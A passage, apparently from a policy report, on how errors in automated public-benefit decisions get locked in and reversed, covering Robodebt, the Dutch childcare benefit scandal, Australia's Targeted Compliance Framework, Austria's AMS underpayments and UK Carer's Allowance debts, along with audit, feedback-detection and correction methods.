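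In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the office, advised management that the office had acted unlawfully towards the families in the Eindhoven case and should compensate them. She became the minister for redress seven years later. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, also recommended compensation. Management did not follow Palmen's advice, and most of the families had to wait until at least the end of 2019 for compensation.

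On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and ruled that parents who had paid part of the cost were entitled to a proportional benefit, and that the office could consider a family's circumstances when it reclaimed money. In 2021 it apologised for having kept to the strict reading for too long.

The strict reading of the statute was never the only possible one, since the court reinterpreted the relevant provisions in 2019 without parliament having amended them. The judges defended the strict reading by saying that the statute seemed to leave no choice and that parliament had wanted strict rules. They were partly right, since a parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed parliament as well as the courts and the government. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

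### Dutch redress at the end of 2026

A new reading of the law did not automatically reopen old cases, so the Netherlands set up a separate redress operation. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied, and the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. Every recognised parent is entitled to at least €30,000. Palmen (2026) puts the average award at about €40,400 in her progress report to parliament, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*. These awards total about €1.8 billion, excluding debt relief, further damages and the cost of running the operation.

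About 14,740 of the recognised parents, roughly a third, had failed the redress operation's first, quicker test. The government recognised them only after a full assessment, in which a caseworker had more time and information and listened to the parent's own account. This is good evidence that a second review can correct many errors when the reviewer has new information.

Parents can object to the result of their assessment. By the end of 2025, the redress operation had received 19,903 objections of all kinds and dealt with 11,200. Of those that received a formal decision, 37% succeeded at least in part. Almost half of the 11,200 ended without a formal decision, often because the two sides settled.

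Some parents lost far more than the standard award covers, such as a house or a business. By June 2026 more than 20,000 had applied for additional damages, and Palmen expected the total to reach about 26,000. Only about 3,300 had received such damages by March, according to the government announcement *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). About 9,000 parents were waiting for a committee that calculated each person's actual losses, and the last of them would have waited 15 years. The government asked them to choose one of two faster routes that mostly use standard amounts.

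The two routes are an online service called MijnHerstel and a foundation called SGH. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reported in September 2026 that four out of five parents choose SGH, although it is slower. SGH was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675 for the government to meet its target of compensating everyone by the end of 2027. At 300 a month, the 7,250 claims it had in July would take about two years, even if no more arrived.

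In June 2026 the Council of State found that the fines the government pays for late decisions no longer gave it an effective incentive to hurry. Palmen acknowledged that the system could not help so many parents in time and had therefore not complied with the law. In October the government sent parliament a bill that sets out clearer steps and deadlines for the help municipalities give parents, according to Enneking (2026) in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*.

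The redress operation has become a decision chain too. Once recognised as a victim, a parent can get debt relief, payments for children and additional damages. A parent who has objected to the first assessment may not want to settle the additional damages until the objection is decided. About 7,400 parents had such an objection pending in February 2026, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026).

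Some errors may also have favoured the parents. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. The dispute concerned people who were recognised partly because the authorities could not show that they had written to them before cutting off their benefit. Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. She said the existing mailing records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent answered it.

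Checking the claim would require reassessing everyone, which Palmen refuses to do. The government had promised that recognised parents would not have to repay their compensation, and she does not want to put them through more uncertainty. If NRC is right, this choice is expensive, because 20,000 minimum payments come to €600 million. Palmen is examining whether later schemes could use the mailing records, so that a doubtful recognition does not lead to further payments.

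### The same mechanisms in different places

| Mechanism | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Errors passing into later decisions | An average became a debt, a penalty and a seized tax refund | A small shortfall became a large debt that reduced other allowances |
| Data that seem to confirm the decision | Silence counted as a failure to explain the discrepancy | A missing reply could count as lack of entitlement, and earlier checks shaped the risk scores |
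| Deference | Collectors relied on the department's figure | Officials saw scores without reasons, and lower courts followed the Council of State |
| Finality | Tribunal rulings ended single disputes without changing the rule | Failed appeals left the debts in place, and the new reading did not reopen them |
| Burden of correction | People had to find payslips from years earlier | Parents had to prove every hour and payment |
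| Cost of turning back | The budget already included the savings | A change of course would have exposed years of strict decisions to challenge |

The Australian tribunal often recognised the error, but its rulings had little effect beyond the individual case. The Dutch Council of State could have changed the practice for everyone, but upheld it for years. An appeal system can therefore fail because everyone follows its wrong rulings, but it can also fail when it rules correctly, if nobody applies those rulings to other cases.

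The software also had a different role in each case. Robodebt's program calculated the alleged debt, so the error was in its rule. The Dutch model only helped decide whom to check. A family with a high score and perfect records could in principle keep its benefit, and a family that CAF selected could lose everything even if the model had played no part.

### Were these failures of policy or of automation?

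Many people regard both scandals as failures of policy that happened to involve computers. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Rowland, Australia's attorney-general, blames the "heartless and disastrous policies" of the previous government, which is also a convenient explanation for her because she belongs to the rival party. The chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's book reaches a similar conclusion on better grounds. Computers had supported Australian benefit staff for years, it notes, and had protected claimants from some serious mistakes as experienced staff left. It blames the hasty introduction of Robodebt and the failure to ensure that the scheme was lawful and well designed.

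The chapter also describes a Swedish student welfare programme that had to handle variations in yearly income. Its case officers explained the calculation and let students correct wrong information immediately. Using income data from another source does not have to lead to false debts.

One way to test the policy explanation is to imagine each scheme with the same rules but no software. Clerks averaging incomes by hand would have produced the same false debt for the woman who lost her job, but far fewer false debts overall. Before Robodebt, the department carried out about 20,000 of these income checks a year. At the scheme's peak, it was starting about 20,000 a week. The promised savings depended on this increase, which was possible only because nobody had to contact an employer before raising each debt. In Australia, automation was part of the policy, so it makes little sense to blame only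 one of them.

The Dutch case fits the policy explanation better. Without the risk model, the Benefits Office could still have reclaimed a whole year's benefit from every family that CAF investigated. Under a proportional rule, the family in the example would have owed €417 instead of €10,000, even with the model in use. The model still caused harm itself, because it used nationality to select people for investigation. It is unclear how many of the recognised parents it selected.

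The policy explanation is strongest on why the errors lasted. Australia ended averaging by telling staff to stop, and the Dutch Council of State ended the all-or-nothing rule with a judgment. Neither change had to wait for new software. Both countries had received written legal warnings more than two years earlier, and the people who could have acted on them chose to carry on.

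## How lock-in can be detected

Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal both drew legal warnings, but many errors in a decision chain never do, so someone has to look for them. Most detection methods provide only part of the evidence needed to establish lock-in.

### Random audits

In a random audit, an agency draws cases by lottery, whether or not anyone has flagged them, and a reviewer decides each one afresh. The reviewer needs the original evidence and the power to collect more. Ideally she does not see the first decision until she has made her own.

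If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly drawn cases include at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 2%, reviewing 149 cases gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This number hardly depends on how many decisions the agency makes, so a national tax office needs to review about as many cases as a large city does. If each review takes three hours, one person can complete the audit in just under three months.

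An audit can find no errors even when an agency makes thousands. If the true error rate were 0.5%, an audit of 149 cases would find nothing 47% of the time, yet an agency that makes a million decisions a year would get 5,000 wrong. Estimating the error rate takes more cases than detecting an error. At a 2% error rate, 149 cases would contain about three errors, while 1,500 would contain about 30 and would typically put the rate between 1.3% and 2.7%. Small groups need their own samples. If recent movers make up 5% of applicants, only about seven of them will appear among 149 cases.

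The American unemployment audits show that random audits are practical. Random audits also reduce the problem of selective labels, although they cannot reveal outcomes that never happened, such as whether a detained defendant would have returned for trial.

### Why appealed cases mislead

Cases that people have already appealed cost less to study, but people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose two offices each make 10,000 decisions. The first serves people who mostly understand their letters, and 20% of those with a wrong decision appeal. The second serves people who are often ill or have trouble reading, and only 2% of those with a wrong decision appeal. At both offices, 0.5% of people with a correct decision appeal.

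| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 200 (2%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 40 | 20 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 49 | 45 |
| Share of appeals that succeed, if tribunals are always right | 45% | 31% |

The second office makes five times as many errors, but it receives fewer appeals and a smaller share of them succeed. A ministry that relied on appeals would send its inspectors to the wrong office.

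Auditing only flagged cases cannot find people whom a system wrongly passed over. Michigan's review of its fraud findings exposed thousands of false accusations, but it covered only people the system had flagged.

### Checking software against the law

Even a random audit finds only the errors that the reviewer can recognise. If she follows the agency's manual and the manual is wrong, she will confirm every wrong decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, describes a similar failure in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The framework is a system of penalties for unemployed people that began in July 2018.

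People who receive unemployment benefits must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Most deal with a contracted employment services provider, which records a demerit if it decides that someone missed a task without a valid reason. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person can meet the requirements. If it decides that she can, she enters the "Penalty Zone", where her first further failure costs her one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, she loses the benefit and must wait four weeks and apply again. A largely automated, rule-based computer system connects these decisions.

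Until April 2022, the law required officials to cancel the payment after a third failure without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, and officials had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, for example when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. But nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The officials did not consider whether cancellation was appropriate either.

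The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), counts 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. A trade report, IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, gives the number of people as 9,642. This is probably a misreading of the Ombudsman's first report, in which the marker for footnote 2 comes directly after 964.

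The error went undetected for about 17 months. Outside lawyers noticed it in September 2023 while advising the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the framework, on another matter. DEWR received draft legal advice in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have acted on the first warning but found that it knew enough to act by March. The months from March to July are the clearest period of lock-in, because DEWR then had good reason to believe that the cancellations were unlawful.

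Quality checks at both agencies could detect when the software didn't follow its instructions, but not when the instructions themselves were unlawful. DEWR tested new versions of the software against its "business rules", its own description of what the system should do. In February 2024 its regular checks found a programming error, caused by earlier repairs to the software, that had wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. Services Australia checked whether decisions had legal support, but it assumed that the automatic cancellations did.

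*Bureaucratic routines and error management in algorithmic systems* (2021) argues that the rigidity of algorithms becomes a problem when organisations fail to coordinate the routine work around them. The Australian case fits this well. DEWR's policy staff thought its lawyers understood how the automated process worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021 Services Australia asked what removing "must" would change and said a meeting to discuss its questions was "critically important". DEWR answered that the bill would support existing processes, and the Ombudsman could find no further concerns raised by Services Australia.

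To check rules against the law, a reviewer would start with the statute instead of the manual. For each decision, she would write down the conditions and whether an official must or may act, then find the code or staff instruction that carries this out. Wherever the statute uses "may", she would look for who makes the choice and where that person records the reasons. A test using an invented job seeker with no reasonable excuse but a strong argument for leniency could have exposed the Australian error, because the software would have cancelled the payment without anyone considering the argument.

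Agencies often test software when they release a new version, but here the law changed and the software stayed the same. The reviewer must therefore repeat the check after every relevant amendment or court ruling.

This method works less well when the meaning of the law is in dispute. Dutch childcare benefit decisions would have passed the check for years, because the highest court accepted the strict reading. Software can also apply the law correctly to a wrong income figure. A legal error does not always change the outcome, since some of the 964 people might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances. DEWR decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payments. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, about two-thirds of the total, which suggests that considering people's circumstances would have changed the outcome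 for most of them.

After the second report, DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted the recommendations addressed to the department. The Point (2026) reported that the government had set aside A$44 million for known problems in the framework, most of it for human decision-makers. On 19 October 2026, DEWR announced that cancellations would resume a week later, according to the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully operated* (2026). The centre and other advocacy groups objected that DEWR had not shown how it would prevent unlawful decisions. Wardley's *Payment cancellations hitting local welfare recipients hard its claimed* (2026) reported that members of a union for unemployed people had joined protests.

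The Antipoverty Centre puts cancellations at more than 80,000 in one year before the pause. This is so much higher than 985 that it must include cancellations made under other powers that DEWR had also paused. A random audit of the new cancellations could test whether officials now exercise the discretion that Parliament gave them. The auditor would need to read the officials' reasons to tell real discretion from routine approval.

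### Warning signs in routine data

Agencies already collect data that can indicate where to look for lock-in. None of this data proves lock-in, and any of it can be misleading.

| Sign | What it may indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers rarely override a decision | They defer to the earlier result | The decisions may be correct |
| Many appeals succeed | The first decisions are poor | People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, or may bring new evidence |
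| Corrections take a long time | Errors are hard to undo | The average leaves out errors that nobody has corrected |
| The citizen pays for false positives | The agency has little reason to look for errors | The agency may still check carefully |

A high override rate can be falsely reassuring, as the Australian framework shows. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27% of them after talking to the job seeker, most often because of medical conditions or confusion about the requirement. This human review protected many people, but the reviewers only asked whether there was a reasonable excuse, so every cancellation that followed was still unlawful.

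A high override rate can result from new information rather than carelessness by the first decision-maker. From July to September 2024, Services Australia found that 51% of the job seekers it assessed could not meet the requirements their providers had set. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason was newly disclosed information. However, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that providers' notes were often minimal, so some of this information may have been new only to Services Australia.

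Low override rates are just as ambiguous. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, points out that nobody can tell from a log of overrides whether a reviewer exercised real judgment or only followed the procedure. He recommends monitoring for changes in override rates, decision times and input data when nobody yet knows which decisions were right. Such monitoring could reveal that reviewers have begun to approve files in seconds, but it would probably have missed the Australian error, because the software behaved the same way before and after the law changed.

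Appeal data can be missing altogether, and a lack of appeals is little evidence of a decision's quality if nobody can appeal it. Job seekers could not seek a review of their demerits or of the assessment that put them in the Penalty Zone, and DEWR could not say how many provider decisions job seekers had challenged.

The measured time to correct a decision depends on when counting begins. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes how Services Australia granted a man an unemployment payment on 21 July 2025 and cancelled it two days later. A tribunal ruled on his case on 16 July 2026. An agency that counts only from the day it receives a tribunal's order would leave out almost a year. Excluding unresolved cases can distort the figure even more. If an agency corrects 90 simple errors in ten days each and leaves ten difficult ones open for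 years, its average for completed corrections is still ten days. It should also publish the number and age of open cases.

One of the six parameters that Dedyaev coded is who pays for false positives. In the Australian framework, people outside the Penalty Zone had five business days to explain a failure before their payments stopped, but people inside it lost their payments immediately. If Services Australia later accepted their excuse, they had already borne the cost of the mistake. A promise of back pay can hide this cost, but a late payment does not prevent an eviction.

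### Adding noise to find a feedback loop

An audit may find wrong decisions without revealing that earlier decisions distorted the data behind them. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, devised a test for such feedback in statistical systems. The test has four steps:

1. Calculate a prediction for each case as usual.
2. Add a small random number, called noise, to each prediction, record it and use the altered prediction.
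3. Calculate the next round of predictions from the new data.
4. Check whether the new predictions are higher where the noise was positive and lower where it was negative.

Today's and tomorrow's predictions for the same person will usually be similar even without feedback, because the person has not changed much. But noise in today's prediction has nothing to do with the person, so if it affects tomorrow's prediction, today's prediction must have changed something in the world or in the records.

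In the simplest case, raising a prediction by one point raises the next one by β points, so β = 0 means that there is no feedback. Wager and colleagues estimate it as

β̂ = Cov(next prediction, noise) / Var(noise).

Their main result is that, with many cases, this estimate centres on the true β with a standard error of about

SD(next prediction) / (SD(noise) × √n),

where SD is the standard deviation and n the number of cases. More cases or more noise make the test more sensitive.

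Suppose an agency gives 10,000 people a fraud risk score with a standard deviation of 20 points and adds noise with a standard deviation of one point. The standard error of the estimated β is 0.2, so a true β of 0.3 would be hard to distinguish from zero. Wager and colleagues show that the agency can reduce this error by first using each person's current score to predict the next one. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of five points, the standard error falls to 0.05 and the feedback is easy to detect.

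The method can also handle feedback that is stronger at some scores than at others or that jumps at a threshold. Wager and colleagues tried it on a search engine's statistical classifier, which the operators were about to connect more closely to other predictive systems. They added artificial feedback to about 50,000 historical records. The method recovered the shape of the feedback fairly well, even though the feedback broke one of the method's assumptions. But they knew roughly where to expect a jump and did not test the method on feedback in live use.

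The test can miss some kinds of feedback that matter in a decision chain. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes that the test assumes feedback acts only through the latest prediction. A fraud label that returns from another agency three years later would violate this assumption. The test also compares higher predictions with lower ones, so it cannot detect an effect that is the same for everyone. Because it treats the model as fixed and follows each case separately, it may also miss feedback that reaches other people when the agency retrains the model.

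Public bodies would also need a legal basis for adding the noise. A tax office might reasonably add noise to a score that ranks similar returns for inspection, although a few people would then face an inspection they would otherwise have avoided. It could not add a random amount to someone's taxable income. The test could not have been used on Robodebt's rule-based averaging, because the averaging calculated debts and made no predictions.

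### Following a correction through the chain

To find out whether a correction has reached everyone it should, an agency has to know which decisions used the wrong data. Provenance records, which log what went into each decision, can show this. Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh argued in 2021 that automated decision-making should be reviewable. They wanted organisations to keep records of the whole process, including commissioning, building and using a system and investigating its results.

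Solozobov proposes recording six things about a decision: its context, its logic, its connections to other systems, indicators of its quality, any human override, and its timing. In his example, a payment with a fraud score of 0.72 passes because the threshold for review is 0.75, but it later turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator who has the model and its inputs can reproduce the score. To judge whether the decision was sound, she also needs to know which rules applied and why the threshold was suitable for that kind of payment.

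According to Solozobov, a rule-based system can supply five of the six parts almost automatically. A statistical model can supply far fewer, and a group of AI agents that delegate tasks to one another can't supply any in full. He based these ratings on analysis and did not test working systems. The ratings may be too high for rule-based systems in government, since van Eck could not obtain the SVB's decision rules for her research.

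Where provenance records are missing, people who know different parts of a system can at least map it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this with a Dutch city's algorithm register, a public list of the automated systems the city uses. The researchers chose Avola, a rule-based program that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. Eight people from the city, civil society organisations and municipal ombudsmen's offices used a method from safety engineering to map who controls each part of the process, what information those people receive and how their control could fail.

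The register described Avola's data, its legal basis, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure. The participants identified hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including wrongful refusals, declining system performance and people's inability to contest wrong decisions. An auditor can use the map to decide where to look, but it is not evidence that any of these failures has happened. De Troya and colleagues studied only one system and did not include its developers.

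Provenance records would allow a more direct test. Suppose a tax office corrects 100 income figures, and the records link the original figures to 250 decisions by other agencies. Recalculation shows that 160 of those decisions should have been different. After 30 days, the agencies have changed 112 of them, so 48, or 30%, still stand. The 30-day limit is arbitrary, and repeating the count after a year would help distinguish decisions that are corrected slowly from those that are never corrected.

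An auditor would still have to read the remaining 48 files. One agency may have chosen not to reclaim money from someone who had relied on the earlier award, and another may have refused to reopen a case because the deadline had passed. The count also misses effects that left no record, such as a caseworker's distrust of someone whose file once contained the wrong figure.

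## How locked-in decisions are reversed

Reversing a wrong decision means correcting the decision itself, finding every later decision that relied on it, recomputing each one under the law in force on its date, and undoing the effects. The first step is rarely the obstacle. The Dutch SVB, for example, can easily carry out a court ruling on child benefit. The other three steps are harder because they involve other agencies, which may not know they have anything to correct.

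### One wrong income figure

Suppose a tax office records a woman's income as €30,000 instead of the correct €24,000. A rent allowance pays €3,000 a year, minus 10 cents for each euro of income above €20,000. A family supplement pays €2,500, minus 5 cents for each euro above the same threshold. She received the correct amounts as advances, so because of the wrong figure she appears to owe €600 of the rent allowance and €300 of the family supplement. A collection office starts deducting €75 a month from her later payments to recover the €900.

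| Decision | What it uses | Result with the wrong income | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Official income | Employer's report | €30,000 | €24,000 |
| B. Rent allowance | A | €2,000 | €2,600 |
| C. Family supplement | A | €2,000 | €2,300 |
| D. Deductions | The debts from B and C | €900 | Nothing |

A dependency graph draws an arrow from each decision to the decisions that use it. Here the arrows run from A to B, from A to C, and from both B and C to D. Following the arrows from A leads to all three decisions that need review.

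The order matters because D depends on both B and C. Suppose the collection office has taken €600 by the time the tax office corrects the income, and only the rent office reacts. The collection office then sees a remaining debt of €300, refunds €300 and closes the file, although she is still owed another €300. To avoid this, the collection office has to wait until both B and C are settled. Tracing can stop early if a recomputed decision comes out the same as before, because nothing that depends on it alone has to change.

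The third step requires the old rules as well as the old data. If parliament has since raised the reduction in the rent allowance from 10 cents to 12, the current program would calculate last year's allowance as €2,520, and the correction would create a false debt of €80. An agency that overwrites its software with each new version may be unable to apply the old rules.

### Keeping the reasons for a decision

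Many decisions have more than one reason, so losing one doesn't always make the decision wrong. The computer scientist Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) addresses a similar problem: which conclusions a program should give up when one of its assumptions turns out to be false. Doyle's system stores the reasons for each belief. A belief is "in" if at least one of its reasons holds and "out" if none does. When the program withdraws an assumption, the system re-examines the beliefs that depended on it and keeps those that have another valid reason.

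Suppose a benefits office has labelled a man a fraudster because his income figures don't match and he submitted a forged invoice. If the mismatch turns out to be the tax office's mistake, the label stays, because the invoice still supports it. If the mismatch had been the only reason, the label would be removed, along with any penalty that depended on it.

Doyle also allowed a reason to depend on missing information. For example, a penalty for ignoring a letter depends on the file containing no reply. When a clerk finds the reply in the wrong folder, the penalty is no longer justified, even though every fact the office originally recorded is still true.

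The most useful part for decision chains is how Doyle's system handles circular reasons. If a housing office keeps a warning about someone because the benefits office has one, and the benefits office keeps its warning because the housing office does, both warnings can remain after the evidence that started them is gone. Each office can answer a complaint by pointing to the other. Doyle's system would drop both warnings once that evidence is gone, because it accepts a belief only if its reasons lead back to something outside the circle.

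The method works only if someone recorded the reasons for each decision, which is the purpose of a provenance record. In government, it would produce only a list of decisions to reopen, because a legal act normally stands until an official with the power to withdraw it does so.

### Compensating for what has already happened

The fourth step resembles a problem addressed in *Sagas* (1987), a database paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. A database normally treats a transaction as all or nothing, so a bank transfer either takes money from one account and adds it to another, or does neither. The database can guarantee this by locking the records until the transaction is finished, but a transaction lasting days would block everyone else who needed them.

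Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into steps T₁ to Tₙ that take effect one at a time. For each step that might need undoing, a programmer writes a compensating transaction, C. If the process fails after step j, the database runs

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

Compensation does not restore the earlier state exactly, because other people may have acted in the meantime. Cancelling a seat reservation frees the seat, but it does not help a passenger the airline turned away while the plane looked full.

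Compensation starts with the last decision in the chain and works backwards, whereas recomputing has to start at the source. In the income example, the collection office should stop the deductions before anyone recalculates the allowances. Otherwise the woman keeps losing €75 a month while two other offices work through their queues.

| Effect | Compensating step | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
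| Deductions from later payments | Refund with interest | Fees and debts from borrowing in the meantime |
| A fraud warning sent to other agencies | A withdrawal sent to the same agencies | Refusals that those agencies have already issued |
| Eviction for unpaid rent | Damages and help with finding a home | The loss of that home, and a change of school for the children |

No later transaction can fully undo an eviction. If someone else is living in the home, moving the first family back would mean evicting a tenant who did nothing wrong. Money is often the only remedy left, as it was for a Dutch mother who said she had lost her home twice.

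An agency could identify in advance the irreversible steps in its debt recovery process, meaning those for which no compensation would be adequate, and put them as late as possible. Before taking one of these steps, an official would check the debt against evidence from outside the chain. This would slow down some legitimate recoveries, but a delayed recovery can usually go ahead later.

### Telling the next agency

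European data protection law already provides a small part of these mechanisms. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects or erases someone's personal data must tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, the organisation must also say who the recipients are. The woman in the example could use this to learn which offices had received the €30,000 figure.

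The article requires an office to tell the recipients of its data about a correction, but it does not require them to make a new decision. The duty also covers only direct recipients. The tax office has to inform the rent office but not the collection office, because it never sent the collection office anything. The collection office received a debt from the rent office, and it learns of the mistake only if the rent office corrects its own record and passes on the correction. Because the article covers personal data, it is little help when the data are right but the program applies an unlawful rule to them.

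Van Eck goes further in PONT Data&Privacy's interview *Marlies van Eck* (2021), arguing that every automated decision system needs a "Kafka button", a way to depart from the program in exceptional cases. Her example is a law under which people are resident where they live "for the most part". A computer can't apply that phrase, so a programmer might translate it as 80% of the time, which can produce the wrong answer for someone who regularly works abroad. People who call to get such a result changed still too often reach an employee who can do nothing because he didn't build the system.

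A Kafka button helps one person with one decision. Van Eck also describes the "no wrong door" principle, which the Dutch government was then working on. Under this principle, the agency that a citizen approaches must search the whole chain for the mistake and may not send the citizen elsewhere. Work had begun with victims of identity fraud. Van Eck would prefer the government to correct errors actively at a central point, an idea she has also advanced with Widlak and Peeters.

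Central correction would shift most of the burden of fixing errors from citizens to the state. As in the case of the wrongly registered car, though, it would have to correct the decisions based on wrong data as well as the data itself. A central office can also make mistakes, and these would reach every agency at once. So people would still need a way to challenge its corrections, and each agency would need someone able to change its decisions.

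### Austria repays three years out of eighteen

An agency can correct one person's case by hand, but when the error is in a rule, it may have to correct hundreds of thousands of cases. The outcome then depends heavily on whether the agency waits for people to apply for a correction.

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, bases unemployment benefit on a person's former net pay. The statute, as reproduced in the legal database JUSLINE, sets the basic amount at 55% of daily net income. To calculate daily net income, the AMS subtracts social contributions and income tax from monthly gross pay, multiplies by 12 and divides by 365. For years it subtracted a 3% unemployment insurance contribution from everyone's pay, including that of low earners who did not owe it.

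A woman from Linz noticed this when she checked her own calculation. According to Kleine Zeitung's *Hunderttausende Fälle*, she had earned €1,124 a month plus €187 in special payments. Three per cent of that is about €39, which lowers the benefit under the basic formula by 71 cents a day, or about €22 a month. This fits the newspaper's report that she will get €20 to €30 for each month. Few people would go to court over that amount, and she had help from the Upper Austrian Chamber of Labour, which represents employees.

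Heute's *Frau klagte* reports that a woman became unemployed in January 2022 and lost her case in the Federal Administrative Court in October 2023. The Administrative Court, which sits above it, ruled in her favour on 3 July 2026.

The mistake arose because legislators who reduced contributions for low earners in 2008 wrote in the explanatory notes, but not in the statute, that this would not affect benefits. In Krone's *AMS-Chef zu Nachzahlung*, Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said that his staff had made no calculation error and had applied the law as parliament meant it. His account has some support, since a court agreed with the AMS as recently as 2023. For low earners, 18 years is a better figure for how far back the error goes, because their contributions were reduced only in 2008. Some newspapers say 25 years, counting from a 2001 provision that allowed the AMS to work with averages.

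It is less clear how far computers made these decisions. The formula is a fixed rule with no statistical prediction. *IT Betriebssicherheit im Arbeitsmarktservice Follow up* (2016), a report by the Austrian Court of Audit (Rechnungshof), states that the AMS completed 623,593 unemployment benefit claims with IT support in 2015. A regulation in JUSLINE's *§ 1 AMSAnwVO Automationsunterstütztes Verfahren* likewise refers to "automation-supported" handling of the agency's payments. Under either description, an official could still have approved each claim. Whether one did probably made little difference here, because an official who followed the agency's reading of the law would have subtracted the same 3%.

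After the ruling, the AMS agreed to recalculate the affected cases and pay the difference, about €135 million in total, without anyone having to apply. The Dutch savers whose tax assessments had become final did not get the same treatment after their court victory. Reports differ on how many Austrians will benefit. The AMS gave a figure of more than 100,000 in finanzen.at's *Nach VwGH-Urteil* (2026), while Heute's *AMS hat Nachricht an alle Arbeitslosen in Österreich* cites a ministry figure of about 250,000. The first number may have been an early lower bound. With 250,000 recipients, the average payment would be €540, although Krone has reported €400.

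The repayment covers only three years because older claims have expired. The government plans to suspend the limitation period from 22 September 2026 so that no more claims expire while the AMS works through the files. The state will still keep roughly the first 15 years of underpayments, and Kopf remarked that it had, strictly speaking, saved money.

#### When a repayment sets off another claim

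Some of the underpaid people had also received social assistance, which their province pays to top up low incomes. If the AMS paid someone €100 too little and the province made up the difference, the missing €100 arguably belongs to the province. Staff working for Peter Hacker, Vienna's councillor for social affairs, made a quick estimate that provinces and municipalities were entitled to €50–70 million of the total, or 37–52%, according to Krone's *AMS-Rechenfehler sorgt für Chaos in Bundesländern*.

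Hacker warned that if the AMS paid everyone directly, social assistance offices would have to reclaim the money from people who might already have spent it. The labour minister, Korinna Schumann, told a parliamentary committee that she hoped to combine the payment and the reclaim but could not promise that every province would take part. The press release on that meeting, OTS's *Sozialausschuss* (2026), also reports her saying that the AMS must look at every single case.

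In this case, the amount of social assistance depends on the amount of unemployment benefit. If the two offices settle accounts between themselves, the recipient gets one correct payment. If the AMS pays her before they settle, she receives too much and then owes money back, so a reversal meant to help her starts a new chain of decisions.

In December 2026 the committee unanimously approved a bill that writes the original intention into the statute. OTS's *AMS-Nachzahlungen* (2026) reports that under the bill the AMS will always subtract the standard contribution, now 2.95%, and that benefits will return to their old level on 1 January 2027. The full chamber had not yet voted. If the bill passes, the same calculation will be unlawful for benefit days in December but lawful for those in January, so the AMS will have to apply the law in force on each day.

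### Carer's Allowance and the failure to average

The British Carer's Allowance goes to people who look after someone for at least 35 hours a week and earn no more than a weekly limit, set at £204 after deductions for 2026–27. Someone who exceeds the limit by a pound loses the allowance for the whole week. The law allows earnings to be averaged when they fluctuate irregularly. But the Department for Work and Pensions acknowledges in *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled* that, from April 2015 to September 2025, the official guidance on averaging was unclear and did not accurately reflect the law.

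Suppose a carer earns £150, £250, £170 and £230 over four weeks. Her average is £200 a week, which is under the limit, so with averaging she keeps the allowance throughout. Without averaging, she is over the limit in two weeks and has to repay the allowance for both. Officials did not properly consider averaging here, though the law allowed it, whereas Robodebt used averages unlawfully.

The DWP is reviewing more than 200,000 cases and expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers. If each carer has one case, about seven in eight reviews will leave the debt unchanged. The department can afford a review this large mainly because it already holds the information it needs in most cases. Carers do not have to apply, which helps people with little spare time and those who never understood why they owed money.

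The department that created the debts also decides which ones to cancel, so it would be sensible to audit a random sample of the cases it leaves unchanged. The review excludes carers whose overpayments had another cause. This error was in guidance for staff. The government is exploring whether to automate the earnings calculation, so a future error could be in the code.

### A deadline that decides the case

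The American settlement in *Sweet v. McMahon* is a useful comparison because it specifies in advance what happens if the agency fails to act. However, it concerns delayed decisions, and the dispute did not involve automation.

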